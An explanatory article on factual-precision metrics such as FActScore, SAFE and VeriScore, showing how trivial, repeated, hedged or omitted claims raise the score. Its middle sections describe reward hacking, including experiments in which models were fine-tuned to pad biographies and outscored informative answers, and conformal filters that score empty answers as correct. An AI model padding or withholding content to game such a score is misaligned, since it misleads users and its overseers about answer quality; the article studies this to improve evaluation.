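# How trivial, generic and repeated claims inflate factual precision scores

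## What does factual precision measure, and what does it leave out?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give long answers that mix correct statements with invented ones. Factual precision is the share of statements in an answer that evidence supports. To measure it, a program splits the answer into claims, short statements it can check one at a time, and looks for evidence on each. If the evidence supports 30 of 40 claims, the answer's factual precision is 75%. Researchers use this score to rank models, pick the best of several answers, and train models to make fewer things up.

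Factual precision can also rise when the answer gets no better. A writer or a language model can increase the share of supported claims by adding obvious statements, repeating true ones or leaving out uncertain ones. Padding means adding claims that raise the score without telling readers more of what they wanted to know.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose someone asks for a biography of Ingrid Solheim, an imaginary botanist, and a model replies:

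> Ingrid Solheim was a Norwegian botanist who grew up in Bergen and graduated in 1894. She published a flora of the Lofoten islands in 1904. She later directed the botanical garden in Oslo and died in 1940.

First, an extractor, usually a language model prompted with many worked examples, turns the three sentences into a list of claims. Newer extractors also replace "she" with the name, because the later steps process each claim separately. The program then retrieves text relevant to each claim, either passages from an encyclopedia article on Solheim or the top results of a web search with the claim as the query. Finally, a verifier, also a language model in most versions, checks whether the retrieved text supports the claim.

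| Claim | In the article on Solheim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solheim was Norwegian | yes | supported |
| Solheim was a botanist | yes | supported |
| Solheim grew up in Bergen | yes | supported |
| Solheim graduated in 1894 | the year is 1896 | not supported |
| Solheim published a flora of the Lofoten islands | yes | supported |
| The flora came out in 1904 | yes | supported |
| Solheim directed the botanical garden in Oslo | no mention | not supported |
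| Solheim died in 1940 | yes | supported |

Six of the eight claims have support, so the factual precision is 6/8, or 75%. In general, let T be the number of claims that the extractor finds in an answer y, and S the number of those that the knowledge source supports. Then

P(y) = S / T

and a model's score is the average of P(y) over a set of prompts.

Older methods judged larger pieces of text. The Solheim biography is wrong when judged as a whole, but so is a biography with one wrong date among fifty correct ones. Judging sentence by sentence doesn't fully solve this, because the first and third sentences above each contain something true and something false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences were mixed in this way. Earlier researchers had either labeled mixed sentences "partial support", a label on which annotators can easily disagree,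 or counted them as failures. Splitting each sentence into separate claims avoids the need for either.

A claim judged "not supported" isn't necessarily false. For *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had annotators check 320 claims against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Because contradictions were so rare, the metric puts contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class. Song and colleagues also examined 80 claims from answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o, half of them supported. The supported claims resembled encyclopedia sentences, while the unsupported ones often combined two facts that didn't appear together in any search snippet. One example was the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. So short, well-documented statements have an advantage even before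 models are optimized for the metric.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore introduced the ratio in this form. Min and colleagues designed it around one task, writing biographies. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia articles, uniformly across categories of fame and world region, and gave three systems of the time the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific, undisputed statements and because Wikipedia covers people fairly well. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the list of claims and human annotators revised it. The annotators merged claims in 34% of cases and split them in 18%, which shows how much T depends on who does the splitting. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant.

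Human scoring cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version, in which a language model reads retrieved Wikipedia passages and judges each claim true or false. The best variant for each of the three systems came within two percentage points of the human score. Because these scores are averages, errors on single claims can cancel out, and the variant that judged individual claims better did not always give the more accurate overall score.

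The definition explicitly assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that pieces of information in the source do not contradict or overlap with each other, and that every claim has equal weight. The last assumption matters most for padding. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source reimplementation, keeps all three.

Answers that decline to respond do not enter the score at all. Min and colleagues wrote rules to detect them, filtered them out, and defined the score of a model M as an expectation over the remaining prompts:

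FActScore(M) = E[ P(y) | M responds ]

Excluding refusals from the score visibly affected Min and colleagues' own results. ChatGPT, in its early 2023 version, declined 14.2% of the requests and scored 58.3% on the rest. InstructGPT declined 0.5% and scored 42.5%. If each refusal had counted as a zero, the scores would have been 50.0% and 42.3%, cutting ChatGPT's lead by about half. Neither convention is obviously right. A refusal is surely better than a page of made-up claims, which would also score zero, but the published convention doesn't penalize refusals at all. Min and colleagues knew this and recommended reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

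The human annotators labelled claims unrelated to the prompt as irrelevant. These claims counted toward the total (T) but not toward the supported claims (S), just like unsupported ones. The automatic version has no such label, so an off-topic claim passes whenever the retrieved text supports it.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published by Jerry Wei and colleagues in 2024, replaced the single Wikipedia article with Google Search. It also rewrote each claim to stand alone and dropped irrelevant claims. VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, also searches Google but extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state in the real world, so it skips advice, opinion and fiction. It uses the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step.

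### What does not enter the ratio

S and T both count claims, regardless of how much information each claim contains. In one biography from the FActScore data, a model wrote that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in various TV shows, and named three. Annotators found support for only one of the three appearances, but the sentence scored 50% because four of its eight extracted claims were supported: that she has appeared in various TV shows, that she has appeared in *ASAP*, that *ASAP* stands for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party", and that *ASAP* is a TV show. The extra credit came from ordinary extraction, not from an attempt to game the metric. Song and colleagues also found "3.2 is a number" among the claims SAFE extracted, and a search is unlikely to refute it.

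Factual precision doesn't measure informativeness (how much a claim adds to what one could assume already) or importance (how much it matters to the question). A claim can be informative but unimportant, such as the colour of a botanist's front door. To be important, a claim must at least be relevant to the prompt, and the metrics cover even relevance poorly. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, list FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore as metrics that credit a supported claim whether or not it is relevant. That description seems slightly too harsh for SAFE, which does check relevance, though unreliably. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant.

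Repeated claims also count separately in the ratio. From a passage about Napoleon's last home, SAFE extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three, but all four count toward T and up to four count toward S. If only "in the world" is unsupported, the passage still scores three out of four. Repeating an unsupported claim can lower the score, so the effect of repetition depends on which claims a model repeats.

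Factual precision also doesn't penalize omission, so every claim in a biography can be correct even if it leaves out the main event of the person's life. Deleting the graduation date and the botanical garden from the Solheim biography raises its factual precision from 75% to 100%. Cutting it down to "Ingrid Solheim was a Norwegian botanist" keeps it at 100%. Min and colleagues give a less artificial example, a biography of Mary I of England with high precision. It covers her parents, the annulment of their marriage and her exclusion from the succession, but never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

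Detecting omissions requires measuring recall, the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. For an open question, nobody has the full list of those facts. SAFE and VeriScore instead set a target number K of supported claims, at which recall counts as complete, and combine recall with precision in a score called F1@K. This score penalises the one-line biography, but its recall part only counts supported claims and does not show which facts are missing.

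### When the score decides something

These gaps are a moderate problem if a researcher only wants to compare two models that nobody tuned for the metric. Both models will produce some trivial and some repeated claims, but the ranking may still hold if they do so at similar rates.

If we sample ten answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest factual precision, we may get the best-informed answer or merely the blandest. Training for factual precision applies the same kind of pressure repeatedly, which shifts the model's habits toward whatever raises the score. A model needs real knowledge to replace a wrong graduation date with the right one, but it needs none to add that Solheim was a person or to stop mentioning dates. This is the usual setting for reward hacking, in which a model raises its training reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose.

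According to Amatya and colleagues, FLAME, a method that Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues published in 2024, ranks a model's answers to factual questions by S/T and trains the model towards the higher-ranked ones. Amatya's team retrained FLAME and four other methods and concluded that the rewards favoured format, length or brevity over factuality and relevance. Some developers have guarded against this in their evaluations. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports the number of supported claims alongside precision and tests helpfulness separately, so that a correct but irrelevant answer does not pass.

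For a while, the pipeline's slowness limited its use as a reward. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report that a typical answer of 14 sentences contains about 23 verifiable claims and so needs 14 extractor calls, 23 searches and 23 verifier calls, which take roughly 100 seconds. They replace these steps with a small fine-tuned model that extracts and verifies all claims in one pass, using each sentence of the answer as a search query. It runs 6.6 times faster, and its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers. They intend it for training as well as evaluation, and insist on counting claims alongside precision to stop models from gaming the score. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured about 11 seconds per reward calculation for both FActScore and VeriScore when the steps ran in parallel, compared with some 200 seconds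 or more in sequence.

Researchers still use the original pipelines, mostly with newer models inside them. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as its primary metric. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs FActScore and VeriScore from their released code and default prompts, with GPT-5.4 for every step. In August 2026, *ElementCheck* (2026) used SAFE, VeriScore and VeriFastScore as baselines, and Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore for the long answers in the common benchmark on which they compared the five training methods. A stronger model should make fewer wrong verdicts, but the score is still S/T, and even a flawless verifier would have to mark "Ingrid Solheim was a person" as supported.

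AI companies also use this scheme. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI took prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, the question set that accompanies SAFE. Its o3 model listed the factual claims relevant to each prompt, then checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool. OpenAI reported the share of claims that were wrong, which is one minus the precision. Listing only relevant claims should keep out off-topic padding, but trivial or repeated claims about the right subject can still count toward the score. For prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI also reported the share of answers with at least one major error. Adding true sentences to an answer can't lower that figure, but an answer that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error.

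## How do trivial, generic and repeated claims raise the score, and by how much?

Padding works through simple arithmetic. An answer with S supported claims out of T scores P = S/T. Now add n claims, and let q be the share of them that the verifier accepts. The new score is

P′ = (S + qn) / (T + n)

Subtracting the old score from the new one gives

P′ − P = n/(T + n) × (q − P)

The first factor is the share of claims in the longer answer that were added, which is always positive. So the score rises exactly when q is greater than P, that is, when the added claims pass more often than the original ones.

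Suppose the evidence supports 12 of an answer's 20 claims, for a score of 60%. Adding 20 claims that are sure to pass raises the score to 80% (32 of 40), and adding 60 raises it to 90% (72 of 80). The answer still contains the same eight unsupported claims, which can mislead a reader as much as before. Their share of the total halves each time the total doubles, so each further percentage point takes more added claims than the last. The first five sure claims raise the score from 60% to 68%, but going from 90% to 95% takes another 80.

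Weak answers gain the most from padding. Doubling the number of claims by adding ones that are certain to be true raises a 40% score to 70% but a 90% score only to 95%. If two models pad at the same rate, the better one stays ahead by a smaller margin. If only the worse one pads, it can overtake the better one with few added claims. For example, seven claims that are certain to be true would put the 60% answer above an unpadded answer that scores 70%.

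Added claims can raise the score even if some of them fail. Claims that pass 80% of the time raise the score of an answer at 60% and lower the score of one at 90%. A fact that was hard to find, with an 80% chance of passing, adds exactly as much as a platitude with the same chance.

### Which claims are likely to pass

There are several ways to find claims with a high q. These sentences could pad the Solheim biography:

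| Trick | Added sentence | What the writer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial claim | Solheim was a person. | Nothing |
| Generic claim | Solheim made contributions to botany. | Her field |
| Paraphrase | Solheim came from Norway and held Norwegian nationality. | One true fact |
| Listing every alternative | Solheim graduated in 1894, 1895 or 1896. | A rough range |
| Related subject | The Lofoten islands lie off the coast of northern Norway. | Something about a better-known topic |

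In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that the two dominant tricks are making vague or trivially true statements and repeating whatever is most likely to be true. They developed a filter against both. For biographies, they also listed statements that are true of almost anyone, for example that the person exists, breathes and has some abilities.

To raise its score by paraphrasing, a model needs to know one true fact. If the copies mean the same as the original, they are all right or wrong together, so q is the chance that the original is right. One of the sample texts that Jiang and colleagues used to elicit repetition has twenty sentences about Kalki Koechlin being Indian. These aren't perfect copies, because they variously say that she is an Indian citizen, is Indian by birth and has Indian roots, and one of these can be true without the others. This is probably one reason repetitive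 text doesn't score 100% in practice.

Listing alternatives is less effective than it looks. If exactly one of k options is right and the extractor turns each into a claim, then q is 1/k. Listing three graduation years therefore helps only an answer that scores below 33%. A single guess among three equally likely years has the same expected value, so listing all three mainly removes the element of chance. Jiang and colleagues give the example of claiming that a coin "lands heads" and "lands tails", which scores 50% without any knowledge. They also include the claim that it lands both ways, which would lower the score to one in three. If the extractor instead keeps the whole sentence about Solheim's graduation as one claim, that claim is true.

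Metrics that search the web will easily count the sentence about Lofoten as supported. FActScore is less likely to, because it retrieves passages only from the article on Solheim, which may not describe the islands. SAFE should drop the sentence as irrelevant, but its relevance check is unreliable.

### Trivia from the extractor

Extracting claims from an answer can add padding that the answer's writer didn't put there. Song and colleagues showed three annotators the claim lists that SAFE and VeriScore had extracted from the same 120 texts and asked them to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. They chose VeriScore's list 93% of the time. Their comments criticized trivial claims like "3.2 is a number", overlapping claims like the four about Longwood House, and vague claims like "All My Sons has key themes", which is true of any play.

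Song and colleagues had switched off SAFE's relevance check for this comparison to save time and money. The check might have removed some of these claims. Extracting unnecessary claims can also lower a score. For example, SAFE extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" from one text, and no search result will confirm that.

The Longwood House claims show that how an extractor splits a sentence can determine whether the score rises or falls. Suppose the answer with 12 of 20 claims supported gains one sentence, which calls Longwood House one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world, and the evidence supports everything except "in the world". An extractor that keeps the sentence whole adds one unsupported claim, which lowers the score from 60% to 57.1%. SAFE's version adds four claims, three of them supported, which raises the score from 60% to 62.5%.

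The extractor can also create duplicates. In an example by Jiang and colleagues, two sentences describe the French footballer Adil Rami as a professional football player, a center-forward and part of a football squad. The extractor produced nine claims, of which three were "Adil Rami is a football player" and two were "Adil Rami plays football". Eight of the nine passed, for a score of 89%, which the paper rounds to 90%. The claim that failed, that he is a center-forward, was the most specific statement in the passage.

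### Models trained to pad

Jiang and colleagues first raised the score by changing only the prompt. They asked a model for a biography of Rami, and it described him as a central defender who had joined AC Milan and taken part in charitable activities. That biography scored 81.5%. They then asked for something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about him, repeated several times in different words. The model replied that he was a professional football player, part of a football squad and a player in a football league, and this response scored 100%.

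That is a single example with an unusual prompt. In a larger test, Jiang and colleagues trained models to pad their answers to an ordinary request for a biography. They first wrote two example biographies for each of five people, one uninformative and one repetitive. The repetitive ones also listed alternatives where the facts were uncertain. They then gave these examples to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and had it write padded biographies of more people. The resulting dataset covered 1,024 people, 112 of them reserved for testing. They fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, on the padded texts.

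They repeated the comparison with other metrics and other subjects. The table gives the scores without their filter:

| Domain and metric | Mistral, normal | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.2% | 35.4% |
| Biographies, FActScore with finer splitting | 53.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 40.5% |
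| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% | 70.3% | 36.0% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 72.7% |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 75.8% | 80.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% | 49.5% | 39.5% |

On biographies, Mistral's FActScore rose 29 points when it wrote uninformative text and 24 points when it repeated itself. GPT-2 scored 82.2% with uninformative text, such as statements that a person exists, while Mistral scored 54.0% when it tried to write real biographies. Anyone who ranked the two models by these scores alone would therefore prefer GPT-2. The table has no normal score for GPT-2, so we can't tell how much the uninformative text raised its score.

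The second row uses a different extraction prompt, which splits sentences into smaller pieces. Mistral's normal score barely changed, while its score for uninformative text fell by seven points. Finer splitting evidently doesn't always inflate the score, though it does in the Longwood House example.

Repetition failed for GPT-2 on biographies, where it scored only 35.4%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a model has to know at least something about a person before repetition can help. This fits the formula, because if GPT-2 gives a wrong nationality and restates it ten times, it adds ten unsupported claims, and q is close to zero for that biography. Claims like "she exists" don't carry the risk of repeating an error. The geography results fit less well, because there GPT-2 scored higher with repetition (80.7%) than with uninformative text (75.8%). Perhaps place names often contain a safe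 fact, such as that a certain lake is a lake.

In medicine, uninformative text raised Mistral's score by just 0.2 points. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this result. Mistral's normal answers already scored 83.4%, which left little room for a gain, but that can't be the whole reason, because its normal score for culture and entertainment was almost as high (81.5%) and uninformative text still added seven points there. The medical platitudes failed about one time in six, so their precision (q) was almost equal to that of the normal answers (P). The medical data consist of questions rather than names of people or places, so a model can't simply state that its subject exists. GPT-2's uninformative medical text scored 49.5%, much lower than its uninformative biographies.

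The scores in the table are for answers that consist entirely of padding. Real answers would more likely mix padding with substance, and Jiang and colleagues tested this as well. They took Mistral's normal biographies, extracted the supported claims, and had GPT-3.5 falsify each with a probability of one half. GPT-4o then merged the claims back into a text. This lowered the average FActScore from 54.0% to 47.7%. The drop was probably so small because the biographies' original errors fell away when the new ones came in. Then they appended sentences from the models trained to pad:

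| Sentences added | Uninformative | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| 2 | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| 4 | 52.4% | 52.0% |
| 6 | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| 8 | 55.8% | 55.3% |
| 10 | 57.0% | 56.2% |

The falsified biographies scored higher than the clean ones after six uninformative sentences were added, or eight repetitive ones. With the filter of Jiang and colleagues, the padded versions never scored as high as the clean ones.

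The padding formula predicts these numbers well. I set q to 0.83, because Mistral's uninformative biographies scored 83.0%, and assumed that each added sentence yields one claim. A falsified biography with 28 claims would then score 50.1%, 52.1%, 53.9%, 55.5% and 57.0% after two, four, six, eight and ten added sentences. All five are within 0.4 points of the measured scores. I chose 28 to fit the data, but it is a plausible number of claims for a short biography.

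These experiments used small, older models that the researchers had deliberately trained to pad, so they show how padding can raise the score, not how often models pad. Mistral-7B also extracted and verified the claims. Its scores for individual biographies correlated at 0.95 with GPT-3.5's, but that was on ordinary biographies, and a stronger verifier might treat vague statements differently.

### Similar problems in older metrics

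Developers of earlier automatic metrics also had to deal with padding. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many of the words and short phrases in a translation also occur in human reference translations. Their companion paper, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002), describes a safeguard against "cheating by repeating a phrase", which counts each word at most as often as it occurs in any single reference. If the reference is "The botanist sailed to Lofoten" and a system outputs "botanist" five times, all five words match but only one counts, so the share of words counted as matches falls from 100% to 20%.

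A system could still output "botanist" once and score one out of one. BLEU therefore multiplies the score by a brevity penalty when the translations in a test set are shorter than the references. With c words in the translations and r in the references, the penalty is

BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c < r, and 1 otherwise

The brevity penalty multiplies the score by about 0.02 when a one-word translation is compared with a five-word reference. Translations that are too long need no extra penalty, because their surplus words don't match anything and already lower the precision.

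Factual precision lacks these protections because open questions have no reference answer to limit how often a fact can count or indicate how long the answer should be. Extra claims therefore raise the score instead of lowering it, as long as they are true.

Metrics for summaries have a related weakness. They measure whether a summary agrees with its source document, often with a model trained for this purpose. Ramprasad and Wallace showed in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) that phrases without content can raise these scores. They looked for word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries and arrived at the fragment "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

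These phrases scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on four of the six metrics tested when used in their place. Appending the phrases to real summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting the summaries' factual errors did. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge is cherry-picked, the score for a sentence about the British release date of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76. Appending random sentences from the source also raised the scores of flawed summaries on most of the metrics. This is closer to padding, since the added sentences are accurate and the errors remain.

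The metric least affected by the content-free phrases was a rating from GPT-4o-mini, prompted to score the summary directly. But this rating relied on the model's prior knowledge. When the source document contradicted well-known facts, the true but unsupported summary scored higher than the supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with a baseline error rate of 0.2%.

Better models may therefore stop content-free phrases from raising the score, since those phrases raise it through scoring errors. They can't stop trivial and repeated claims from raising it, because accepting those claims is correct when they are true.

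## Does hedging, vagueness or silence also raise the score?

A writer can raise factual precision without adding any claims, by changing or dropping the doubtful ones. Karen Holt, another imaginary person, is a composer whose biographer thinks she was born in 1952 but isn't sure. He can hedge ("Holt may have been born in 1952"), be less specific ("Holt was born in the 1950s") or leave out the date. Honest writers do all three, so these choices are harder to judge than the addition of a trivial claim like "Holt was a person".

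### What the pipeline does with each

Silence is the simplest case, because the extractor never sees the date. If an answer loses m claims, of which a share r would have passed, its score changes by

m/(T − m) × (P − r)

So the score rises when the dropped claims pass less often than the rest. In the answer with 12 of 20 claims supported, dropping five claims that each had a 40% chance of passing raises the expected score from 60% to 66.7% (10 of 15). Adding five claims that were certain to pass raised it to 68%, a similar gain. But dropping claims also removes errors, here three on average, along with two true claims.

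A less specific claim goes through extraction and verification like any other. Anyone born in 1952 was born in the 1950s, so the claim about the decade is at least as likely to be true as the claim about the year. The verifier is correct to accept the decade.

The effect of a hedge depends on the software. Published tests of how extractors treat hedges are hard to find, so what follows is inferred from how the pipelines work. Given "Holt may have been born in 1952", an extractor might drop the hedge and pass on "Holt was born in 1952", which scores the same as if the writer hadn't hedged. Or it might keep the hedge. If the encyclopedia gives 1954, a strict verifier will reject the hedged claim, but a lenient one might accept it as a statement about what is possible. With the lenient verifier, putting "may" in every sentence would bring any answer close to 100%. An extractor that looks only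 for verifiable claims, as VeriScore's does, might skip the sentence, which has the same effect as leaving it out.

If the date has a 40% chance of being right, the expected score of the 60% answer is 59.0% when the extractor drops the hedge, 60% when it skips the hedged claim, and 61.9% when a lenient verifier accepts the hedged claim.

### The year, the decade and the century

Suppose readers know only that Holt was born between 1900 and 1999, and they consider each year equally likely. The biographer, who knows more, gives 1952 a 40% chance and the 1950s as a whole an 80% chance.

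We can measure informativeness in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. A claim that narrows the 100 possible years to k carries log₂(100/k) bits. Its expected information is this number times the chance that the claim is right.

| What the biographer writes | Chance of being right | Information | Expected information | Expected score of the 60% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1952 | 0.4 | 6.6 bits | 2.7 bits | 59.0% |
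| Born in the 1950s | 0.8 | 3.3 bits | 2.7 bits | 61.0% |
| Born in the 20th century | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 61.9% |
| Nothing | – | 0 bits | 0 bits | 60.0% |

Factual precision ranks naming the century first and ranks saying nothing above giving the exact year. Expected information ranks the year and the decade equally, because the decade is twice as likely to be right but carries half as much information. It ranks the century last, tied with saying nothing.

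Expected information is also flawed, because it doesn't penalize a wrong date. Suppose a wrong claim does as much harm as c bits do good. The year is then worth 2.7 − 0.6c bits and the decade 2.7 − 0.2c. The decade is better than the year for any positive c, and better than silence until c reaches about 13 bits, so the biographer should give the decade anywhere in that range. Factual precision rightly scores the decade above the year, but it wrongly scores the century higher still.

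He could also write "Holt was born in the 1950s, possibly in 1952", which gives readers more information than any row of the table. If the extractor turns this into two unhedged claims, the first passes 80% of the time and the second 40%, for an average of 60%, so the expected score doesn't change.

### Accuracy against informativeness

Yaniv and Foster studied this trade-off in human judgment. In the three studies in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), participants ranked estimates of uncertain quantities. One question, described again in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct number was 159. Only the wide range contains that number, but 90% of participants preferred the narrow one. A verifier would accept the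 wide range and reject the narrow one.

To explain such preferences, Yaniv and Foster divided an estimate's error by the width of the stated range. The estimate "120–140" misses 159 by about 1.5 times its width, while "130–132" misses it by 14 times its width. On this measure, an error counts for more when the speaker gave a narrower range. Widening a range reduces the relative error but makes the estimate less informative, and the participants' rankings fitted a model that adds the two considerations together.

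In another experiment in the 1997 paper, 44 students chose how much detail to give when answering 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight, as if a friend had asked. For each question, they picked one of several scales, which might run from the whole range through centuries and decades down to the exact year. If they had always used the finest scale, they would have been right 5% of the time. When they chose it themselves, they were right 56% of the time. On the coarser scales, apart from the one that covered the whole range, they were right 37% to 55% of the time. So they gave details when they knew them and were vaguer when they didn't, which is what we'd want from a model.

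If anything, people are too precise. When Yaniv and Foster asked for ranges that would contain the truth with 95% certainty, only 43% of the ranges did. To reach 95%, a typical student would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide. This need not be simple overconfidence. A blog post co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern argues that people answering under uncertainty want guesses narrow enough to be informative and broad enough to be accurate.

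Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) proposed that people want an answer to meet a minimum of confidence and a minimum of informativeness, and that those who know too little can't satisfy both at any level of detail. When they couldn't, respondents often gave answers they weren't confident in, even though they were free to answer more coarsely. Being allowed to say "don't know" gave them an alternative. Silence is the right choice in such cases, and a metric that always penalized it would encourage models to guess.

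### TruthfulQA's two scores

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that can lead people and models to repeat misconceptions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?". An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that answers "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues point this out and score informativeness separately, loosely comparing truthfulness and informativeness to precision and recall.

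Human evaluators assigned one of 13 labels for truth and one of 12 for informativeness, each with a fixed score. These are some of the examples in their guidelines:

| Kind of answer | Example | Truth | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-answer to an answerable question | I have no comment. | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Tautology | You smash a mirror. | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Vague | Voodoo dolls have many uses. | – | 0.2 |
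| Hedged and true | A guess, marked as unsure, that the harm from a falling penny depends on its speed | 0.8 | – |
| Hedged and false | I'm not sure of the exact percentage, but I think it's around 10%. | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A dash means the guidelines don't use that example for that score. "I have no comment" gets full marks for informativeness when nobody could know the answer, as with the winner of the 2032 presidential election.

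The treatment of hedges is sensible. The last answer in the table repeats, with a hedge, the myth that people use 10% of their brains. The hedge raises its truth score from 0.0 to 0.2, still below the 0.5 threshold for counting as true. Hedging a true answer lowers its score by 0.2. Hedging every sentence therefore helps only a model that is usually wrong, and only slightly.

Lin and colleagues also tested a prompt that told GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. True answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%, but answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from answers that said little. The prompt also reduced false but informative answers, the kind most likely to mislead, from about 79% to 42% (calculated by subtracting the true and informative answers from all informative ones).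 Scoring truth and informativeness separately shows both this benefit and the loss of content, which a truth score alone can't separate.

### Deleting claims until a guarantee holds

For long answers, Mohri and Hashimoto turned silence into a method with a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, start from the observation that an answer becomes safer as it becomes less specific. Their theory covers any sequence of answers that ends in saying nothing. In practice, their program deletes the least certain claims:

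1. A model answers a question, and an extractor splits the answer into claims.
2. A scoring function rates how confident the model is in each claim. The best one had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how often the claim came up again.
3. People check every claim in a set of calibration answers. For each answer, the program finds the lowest cut-off at which only true claims remain, and continue to remain at every higher cut-off.
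4. The program picks a cut-off that is high enough for the desired share of these answers, deletes all claims below it from new answers, and merges the rest into a text.

Suppose there are 49 calibration answers and we accept an error rate of 20%. The program sorts the 49 cut-offs and picks the 40th. If a new answer comes from the same distribution, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall into any of the 50 positions among and around the sorted ones. In 40 of these 50 cases the chosen cut-off is high enough. More generally, for an accepted error rate α,

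Pr(all remaining claims are true) ≥ 1 − α

Requiring every claim in an answer to be correct is a stricter standard than factual precision, because a single false claim fails the whole answer. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter raised the share of entirely correct biographies by GPT-4 from about 25% to about 80%, but it deleted about half of the claims. The share rose by about 15 points on both search-engine questions and mathematics problems, where the filter deleted about a quarter and a tenth of the claims, respectively. These figures are rough because Mohri and Hashimoto labelled only 50 answers for each task.

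In one example, GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy gave his date and place of birth and said he had been nominated three times for a literary award. Filtering removed these details and left a blander but still useful biography, which says only that he worked for *The Globe and Mail*, covered national and international news, wrote several books on Canadian politics and history, and taught at several universities.

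### Guarantees that empty answers satisfy

Mohri and Hashimoto warned that the cut-off may be so high that nothing remains. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that deleting entire answers with the right probability would trivially satisfy the guarantee. For example, a program that deletes 80% of answers at random and leaves the rest unchanged meets an 80% target without checking any claims. By contrast, the paper's own method retained close to 80% of the claims at 90% factuality.

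The better a real filter's confidence scores separate true claims from false ones, the less it resembles the random filter. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tested a real filter on GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, using questions people had typed into Google. Before filtering, every question got an answer, and 65.33% of the answers were fully supported. At a 95% target, only 17.23% of the questions got an answer, and 89.14% of those answers were fully supported.

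Multiplying these figures out shows what the filter did to 100 questions:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported answers | 65 | 15 |
| Answers with an unsupported claim | 35 | 2 |
| Empty answers | 0 | 83 |

Since empty answers count as correct, the filtered model scores about 98%. The filter removed nearly all the flawed answers, but also three quarters of the good ones. That loss might be acceptable for drug doses, where a wrong answer can kill someone, but hardly for a search engine. A month earlier, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found the same pattern with older models. In two cases, only 78.48% and 71.72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported.

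In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed measures that expose this. The non-empty rate is the share of answers with at least one claim left after filtering, and non-vacuous empirical factuality is the share of those non-empty answers that are entirely correct. Sufficient correctness measures whether an answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question. A further version includes only questions whose original answer contained enough correct information, to separate damage done by the filter from weaknesses of the original answer.

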